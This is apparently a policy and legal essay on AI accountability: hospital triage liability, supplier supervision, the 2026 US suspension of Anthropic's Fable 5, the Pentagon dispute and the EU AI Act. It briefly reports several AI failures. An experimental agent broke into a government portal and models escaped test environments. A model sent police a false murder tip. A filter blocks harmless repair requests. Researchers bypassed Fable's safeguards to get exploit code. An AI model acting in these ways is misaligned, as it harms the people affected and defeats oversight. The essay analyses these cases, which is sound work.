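Developers may choose the most lenient overseer. Credit rating agencies, which bond issuers choose and pay, gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Ball's plan includes safeguards against overseers competing to be lenient, and the government could withdraw an overseer's authority. But it would need enough expertise of its own to recognise a bad overseer, and it was short of that expertise to begin with.

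The legal protection is a more serious problem for injured patients. A developer could argue that a hospital misused the model by going against its instructions. If a court agreed, the patient could claim only from the hospital and the builder, who may not be able to pay. The protection might also increase the state's responsibility. If the law lets a private body grant immunity from lawsuits, issuing its certificates could count as exercising governmental authority under Article 5 of the Articles on State Responsibility, and a carelessly issued certificate would then be an act of the state.

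### Supervising a supplier through its customers

Financial regulators faced a similar problem when banks moved their computing to a few cloud companies that no bank regulator supervised. The EU responded with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The EU's financial authorities use the registers to identify critical suppliers, considering how many important firms depend on each one and how easily those firms could replace it. In November 2025 they designated the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

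An overseer can demand information from a critical supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. A supplier that withholds information faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. It does not have to follow the recommendations, but national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. In Britain's comparable system, the Treasury designates critical suppliers, and the financial regulators can make rules for them and give them directions.

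This approach could be very useful to countries that depend on foreign developers. A critical supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within a year, or financial firms must stop using it. A health ministry with similar powers could put pressure on an American developer through the hospitals it already licenses. If every hospital also had to list in the register the model behind each of its tools and the company that sold the tool, the ministry might discover that 800 of its 1,000 hospitals relied on a single model. It would then know, before any of them failed, that their failures were likely to be correlated.

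Financial regulators designed their oversight of suppliers mainly to keep services secure and running. A triage model that never goes offline but consistently ranks patients with stigmatising labels too low could pass such an inspection, so a health ministry would have to add tests of accuracy. The threat to cut off a supplier also becomes less believable as more hospitals depend on it, because a ministry can hardly order 800 emergency departments to switch off their software on the same day. The ministry would first need to make hospitals practise working without the software.

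### Whom experts hold responsible

Experts broadly agree that responsibility lies with the suppliers and the state. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds in late 2025. Participants rated how responsible different groups were for addressing 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). After each round, they saw one another's reasons and could change their answers. The median rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 for most risks.

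AI users and members of the public affected by other people's use of AI were the most exposed to the risks, but the affected public scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. One participant compared developers to social media platforms and called them "the best point of intervention". Another put more weight on governments because "it ultimately falls on them to protect the public".

Saeri and colleagues defend the focus on developers by arguing that one safeguard in a model can reduce many risks at once, and that deployers would act too late or on too small a scale to prevent the worst harms. They also argue that developers will not do enough voluntarily, because a company that slows down to make its models safer bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to others.

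The survey is good evidence of what specialists expect, but it does not show who should pay the injured woman. Its definition of responsibility combines an obligation to act, the ability to act and a causal contribution to the harm, so two experts could both answer 5 for different reasons. The survey also covered broad risks, such as weapons, false information and discrimination. The argument that deployers act too late is weak for a misranked patient, because the hospital can test the tool before using it on patients. If two groups are both primarily responsible, the problem of many hands returns, because each can wait for the other to act.

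### An average that hides the worst hospitals

A government that supervises five developers may still need to supervise the 50,000 deployers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that safety is often a property of the systems and processes around a model. They expect frontier developers to control the most important of these systems, but others, such as those in an emergency room, are outside any developer's control.

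Suppose a model ranks patients for 1,000 hospitals of equal size. At 950 of them it misranks 0.5% of patients. At the other 50, whose doctors use unusual abbreviations in their records, it misranks 10.5%. The overall error rate is 1%. A developer that tests its model on pooled records could meet a 1% standard without learning that the model misranks about one patient in ten at 50 hospitals. Those hospitals could find out by checking a few hundred of their own past cases.

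Deployers may check less if they believe that somebody more expert already has. As an invented example, suppose 100 dangerous faults appear in hospital triage tools each year. Developers catch 80 of them and hospitals catch half of the rest, so 10 reach patients. A new regulator then pushes developers to catch 85, but hospitals are reassured and stop testing. Now 15 faults reach patients, so stricter supervision has made emergency rooms more dangerous. A hospital that remains liable to its patients has a good reason to keep testing, but a law that moved all liability to the developer would remove that reason.

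A hospital might also use another AI model for the checking, which is cheaper than paying a doctor to review old cases. Kim and colleagues tested this by having some models grade others. The graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company. A hospital that used one developer's models both to rank patients and to check the rankings would therefore tend to miss the errors the models shared.

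### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can correct or withdraw a model that it hosts, but not the copies of an open-weight model that hospitals have downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but those hospitals may keep using the old one and may never hear about the flaw.

How much this weakens the supervision of frontier developers depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, a language-model researcher, measures the gap by counting the days since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a fixed index. By this measure, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out.

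The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, compared with an average of four months for general ability in May. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The estimate also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have already seen.

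On any of these estimates, a rule restricting frontier developers keeps a dangerous capability from customers for months rather than years. The downloadable version may also have weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 helped with hacking and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but may have been harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

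Many people who use open-weight models do not run them on their own computers. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September report by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models, were open-weight. The open-weight model Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more specialised chips, which few hospitals own. Most hospitals that wanted such a model would have to rent it from a hosting company, and a regulator could order that company to stop offering it. But models from a few developers can reach the public through many independent hosts, according to *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*. A recall would then require an order to each host, and some would be abroad.

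Open-weight models have some advantages for accountability too. A downloaded model does not change overnight, so a hospital that has tested it knows what it is running, and a faulty update cannot reach every hospital at once. If a patient sues years later, an expert can examine the same version, provided somebody has kept a copy.

A triage tool doesn't need the most capable model. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A small software company could build a usable triage tool on either and install it on a hospital's own hardware. If that tool turned out to be dangerous, no developer or hosting company could switch it off, and a regulator that had supervised only developers would first have to find out which hospital was running it.

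## Government orders to frontier developers

In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models. Congress had passed no law on withdrawing AI models, and the government had published no rule. Anthropic's customers learned that an organization that rents a model instead of downloading one, such as a hospital, can lose access to it in an evening.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

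Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend software against attack.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

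At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed an export licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere, even in the United States. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

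Lutnick had used an "is-informed letter", a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and on a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. No earlier worldwide ban had been based on that rule.

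Officials feared that hostile users could get past Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. One official told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Anthropic had handled the problem recklessly and lost the government's trust. Another told Politico that the government imposed the controls as a last resort, after begging the company for hours to cooperate. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible worry about a China-linked group, but cites only anonymous sources.

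On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July.

### What Anthropic disputed and what it agreed to

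Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow trick. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to such tricks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. It later reported that eight other models could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. If so, attackers could still get from other models what the suspension was meant to deny them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

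The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user gets answers but never sees the model's parameters, which are the technology itself. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that a pending bill would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. The government's best reply is that a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, perhaps too soon for a court to settle the question.

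*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick set three conditions for the models' return. Anthropic had to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests too. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, a team of its staff to work on government priorities, and computing power for government tests.

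### What the shutdown meant for a hospital

The letter reached Anthropic at 11:21 p.m. Paris time on a Friday. Claude Fable 5 was three days old, so few hospitals had probably come to rely on it. But *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for customers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned about software that automatically adopts a developer's latest model. A triage tool built that way could have switched to Fable on Tuesday and lost access by Saturday morning.

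The builder could have switched the tool to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, and the nurses might not have noticed. But nobody would have tested the substitute on that hospital's patients, and it might have made different mistakes. The law firm advises companies to check their validation procedures and their sector's rules before they switch, and to keep records of when access stopped and which model took over, which a patient injured that weekend would also want.

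Complying with the letter as written would also have been awkward for deployers. An American hospital, for example, would have had to find out which of its doctors and nurses were foreign nationals and stop them from using any software that sent requests to Fable.

### A request to OpenAI and a review that companies can decline

OpenAI received no such letter, but it said the government had asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model openly. Instead, when it announced the model on 26 June, it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

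Both episodes followed an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, which Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* summarises, developers may give the government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order expressly creates no licence requirement.

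Officials settled the details with the companies in early August but had still not published them by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reviewed the arrangement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the text, reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, the developer must limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs.

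On 29 September the leaders of six technology companies also signed a White House accord on controls and audits. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* gives the timetable that the companies and the White House discussed in early December. The companies are to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent board will judge whether they keep to the accord and should meet by 31 January 2027.

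No published American rule requires a developer to get approval before it releases a model, but developers have reason to behave as if one did. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026).

### The Pentagon and Claude's restrictions

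While Lutnick worried that Claude's safeguards were too weak, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to remove restrictions. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted military use of Claude and threatened to end a $200 million contract. Csernatoni and Pawlak recount that Anthropic refused to permit two uses, fully autonomous killing and mass surveillance of people in the United States. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. OpenAI had a military contract within hours of the ban.

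Because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts and got different rulings. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the statute before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco is mainly about adversaries who sabotage government systems. In August, Lin ruled the designation under that statute unlawful, finding that officials had wanted to make an example of a company that criticised them.

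The second statute covers anyone able to deny or disrupt the technology. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse a lawful military task. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she argued that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk Congress had in mind.

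The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work. Other federal agencies can still buy it. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

The court did not order Anthropic to write different software, so the company can keep its two restrictions if it is willing to lose the Pentagon as a customer. If the Pentagon switches to a more permissive supplier, whatever Pentagon staff do with that supplier's model is an act of the United States, and they have one fewer safeguard against an unlawful strike or search. A department that insists on removing a supplier's limits ought to put more effort into its own safeguards.

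### What the power to stop a model does to responsibility

A state's duty to prevent harm depends partly on its capacity to do so. Iran lost the Tehran embassy case because it had the means to protect the building and did not use them. Until June 2026, the United States could have argued that it had no practical means of stopping an AI developer, but that month the Commerce Department cut off worldwide access to a model in one evening. The department may have lacked the legal power to do this, but a state cannot rely indefinitely on a gap in its own laws to excuse a failure to prevent harm.

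The Medicare break-in in Australia happened six days later, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. The timing gives Australia's argument limited support, because Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals' use of two named models. Even under a similar letter, OpenAI's American staff would not have needed an export licence to run an internal experiment, and nobody in government is known to have heard of the agent. The June order is much better evidence that the United States can stop a model on public sale than that it can supervise a test.

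Reviews before release also change what officials know. If government testers have a model for 30 days and watch it break out of a test environment, the United States can't later claim surprise when it breaks into a foreign ministry. But the reviews are about hacking, so officials would not learn about triage errors from them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, according to Axios, so the Medicare agent would probably never have reached the reviewers.

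Attribution depends on what the government told the developer to do. The June letter was an act of the United States because the Commerce Department is a state organ. Attribution of the wider shutdown is less clear, since Lutnick had asked Anthropic to exclude only foreigners. But Anthropic could not tell who was foreign, so it could obey that evening only by excluding everybody. A court could therefore treat the wider shutdown as incidental to the instruction. If Anthropic had built a nationality check within a week and still kept its American customers locked out, that would have been its own decision.

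A foreign hospital that lost its software would still need to show that the United States had broken an obligation. Trade agreements might contain such an obligation, but they usually let governments restrict exports for security reasons.

Responsibility for the new filter's refusals is harder to assign. Suppose the filter stops a hospital's technicians in Lyon from repairing a flaw in their records system because the request looks like hacking, and criminals get in through that flaw. If American officials only told Anthropic to close the loophole, Anthropic chose the filter's design, just as a carmaker chooses a car's design even though the law requires brakes. If they specified which requests to block, Anthropic was following their instructions when it blocked this one, and under Article 8 the refusal could be the state's own act. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government on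 the filter, but the two negotiated in private, so the hospital could not easily find out which happened.

A request can count as an instruction under Article 8, which does not require a formal order. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because the government had asked it to, so a claimant could attribute the delay to the United States. The government's clearance of the model on 8 July only gave permission, as a licence does, so it did not make the United States responsible for GPT-5.6's mistakes. Officials who want to avoid responsibility for a developer's conduct therefore have a reason to keep their requests vague, which also makes the requests harder for others to judge.

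### Governments that need the companies they supervise

In the spring of 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examine their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renewed similar agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. According to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, its testers often work on versions with reduced safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Anthropic has promised staff and computing power, which help with those tests but also mean that the company is providing some of the resources for its own examination.

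CAISI's search for a director shows how hard it is to find people who are both expert and independent, the two qualities Thompson wants in an overseer. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job, but held it for only four days. White House officials were reportedly uneasy about his ties to Anthropic (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). The centre also lacks a permanent basis in law, so a later administration could abolish it without asking Congress.

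Governments also depend on the developers they buy from, though their position is stronger here. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that it could not stop using it immediately, but it had a replacement supplier almost at once. A company's refusal causes the government delay and expense when other developers can do the work. If Anthropic had been the only one able to do it, its two restrictions might have become American policy whether or not the Pentagon agreed.

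Anthropic did not give in when the Pentagon threatened its $200 million contract, a small sum for a company that investors valued at $965 billion in May. The export controls, which took its best product off the market shortly before it hoped to sell shares to the public, did lead to concessions. Bove points out that investors would dislike a company whose models the government could turn off at will. A government that wants to direct a frontier developer evidently gets further by threatening the developer's sales to everyone than by refusing to buy from it.

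Developers nonetheless make most of the decisions about release and delay. In April 2026 Anthropic decided on its own that an earlier version, Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to sell to the general public. It chose who could have access, and by June it had added 150 organisations in fifteen countries. When Lutnick attached his own list to the letter of 26 June, the government took over the choice of who could have access, which Anthropic had been making for two months.

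On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

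A voluntary pause may make everybody safer, but the company can end it at any time. A government that cites the pause as part of its own diligence should at least have checked that the company has actually paused and decided what to do when the pause ends. Goodin asks roughly the same of anyone who leaves a task to somebody else.

### A statute or a letter

The Center for American Progress, on the left, calls the new American system a licensing regime that is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, made the same complaint as early as 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Just Security had argued that the president could not lawfully require permits for AI models without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The administration used export law to get a similar result from one company without claiming a general power to require permits.

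The main argument for a statute is that it would guard against abuse and error. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives one political party early access to the best models before an election and denies it to the other. The Center accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants disclosure and judicial review when that happens. Errors are also more likely when few people see the evidence. Kessler told Congress that no other department had to approve the June letter. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand, but said the government based the decision on its own assessment of the risk.

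The Atlantic Council proposes that Congress require public criteria for restricting a model and a way to appeal a restriction. CAISI would do the safety reviews, and the export bureau could act only on CAISI's written finding. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. Congressional committees would get that finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

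Supporters of fast executive action can answer that a method for bypassing safeguards spreads in hours. Evidence about the method may show attackers how to use it, so officials can't publish everything. A fixed list of criteria will not cover a danger that nobody expected. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

That criticism applies to one part of the Atlantic Council's plan. If officials must find ongoing harm before they act, they have to wait until someone has been harmed, but under the climate opinion a diligent state should respond to plausible signs of danger. A threshold of serious and credible risk would fit the duty better. The 30-day limit would not have helped Anthropic's customers, because the controls lasted only 18 days.

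A statute can let the government act quickly in the first few days, when speed matters most. Congress could allow the Commerce Department to suspend a model at once, with the suspension ending after, say, five days unless CAISI had explained in writing what the model could do that other available models could not. Anthropic says eight other models could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Under this rule, the order would have ended two weeks earlier if CAISI had confirmed that claim by 17 June. A contrary finding would have given the government a much better answer to its critics.

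The secrecy is harder to defend after the emergency has passed. Without knowing the threshold, developers can't plan for it and voters can't judge whether the government was too strict with Anthropic or too lenient with OpenAI. In July, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the bureau making policy through private letters to single companies, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

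### Countries that host no frontier developer

Everyone outside the United States lost access to Fable and Mythos in June without having any say. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened allied countries' cyber defences. American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

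A foreign order could change a model as well as cut off access to it, though a change would be less visible. Csernatoni and Pawlak worry that the US government could press a developer to weaken a model's safeguards after a European hospital or ministry had tested it. They conclude that Europe cannot rely on a supplier's promises and needs its own controls on how organisations use AI. In the June episode, Anthropic's filter instead became stricter, but this also changed the product overnight for customers in countries that had no part in the talks.

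A health ministry with no developer to supervise can still require hospitals to keep a tested substitute and to have nurses who can rank patients without software. One option is an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers, which the US government cannot switch off by sending a letter to the developer. The ministry has less control over what information it receives. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but Axios could not establish whether any foreign government will count as a trusted partner under the August arrangement.

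Countries can also set conditions for selling in their markets, though this works better for countries with larger markets. Suppose a developer earns €8 billion a year in the EU and €40 million in a small country outside it, and each demands extra testing that would cost €500 million a year. The developer will do the tests for the EU but leave the small country, whose hospitals will then have no model. The small country would do better to ask for the test results that the developer has already produced for the EU, which cost almost nothing to send.

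### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model recalled. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

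Unlike Lutnick, the Commission works under a published statute, must hear the company before fining it, and can lose in court, but it is also slower. A recall would hurt European hospitals as much as the June order did, so the Commission can use fines and demands for information more credibly than a recall.

Its first big cases may concern the break-ins. The Next Web reported in October, citing Euronews, that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations of both companies could open before the end of the month.

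Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to such tests. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Medicare agent was experimental and OpenAI had never sold it, so on a plain reading the exemption covers it. There is also a reasonable policy argument for the exemption, because a developer has to try out dangerous abilities to measure them and might test less if every failed test could lead to a fine.

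The Commission could reply that the same article excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, and that a live government website meets that description. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agent to break into anything. The Commission has a better argument where the model was already on sale. Anthropic had been selling Claude Haiku 4.5 for months when the model sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, so those tests took place after its release.

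The Commission could also rely on Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks, including those that stem from a model's development. This suggests that legislators meant to cover at least some of what happens before a sale. But the duty applies only to companies that have put such a model on the European market, and the risk has to matter at Union level. An intrusion into an Australian statistics portal is, by itself, weak evidence of such a risk. The Commission would have to argue that the same containment flaw could just as easily have let an agent into a European system.

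If the companies win this argument, European supervision will start only when a model goes on sale, after the stage when many of the break-ins happened. If the Commission wins, it will need to see how American companies run their internal tests, and may want its own experts to try the models before release. Under the theory in Lutnick's June letter, letting those experts use the model would be an export that requires a licence from Washington.
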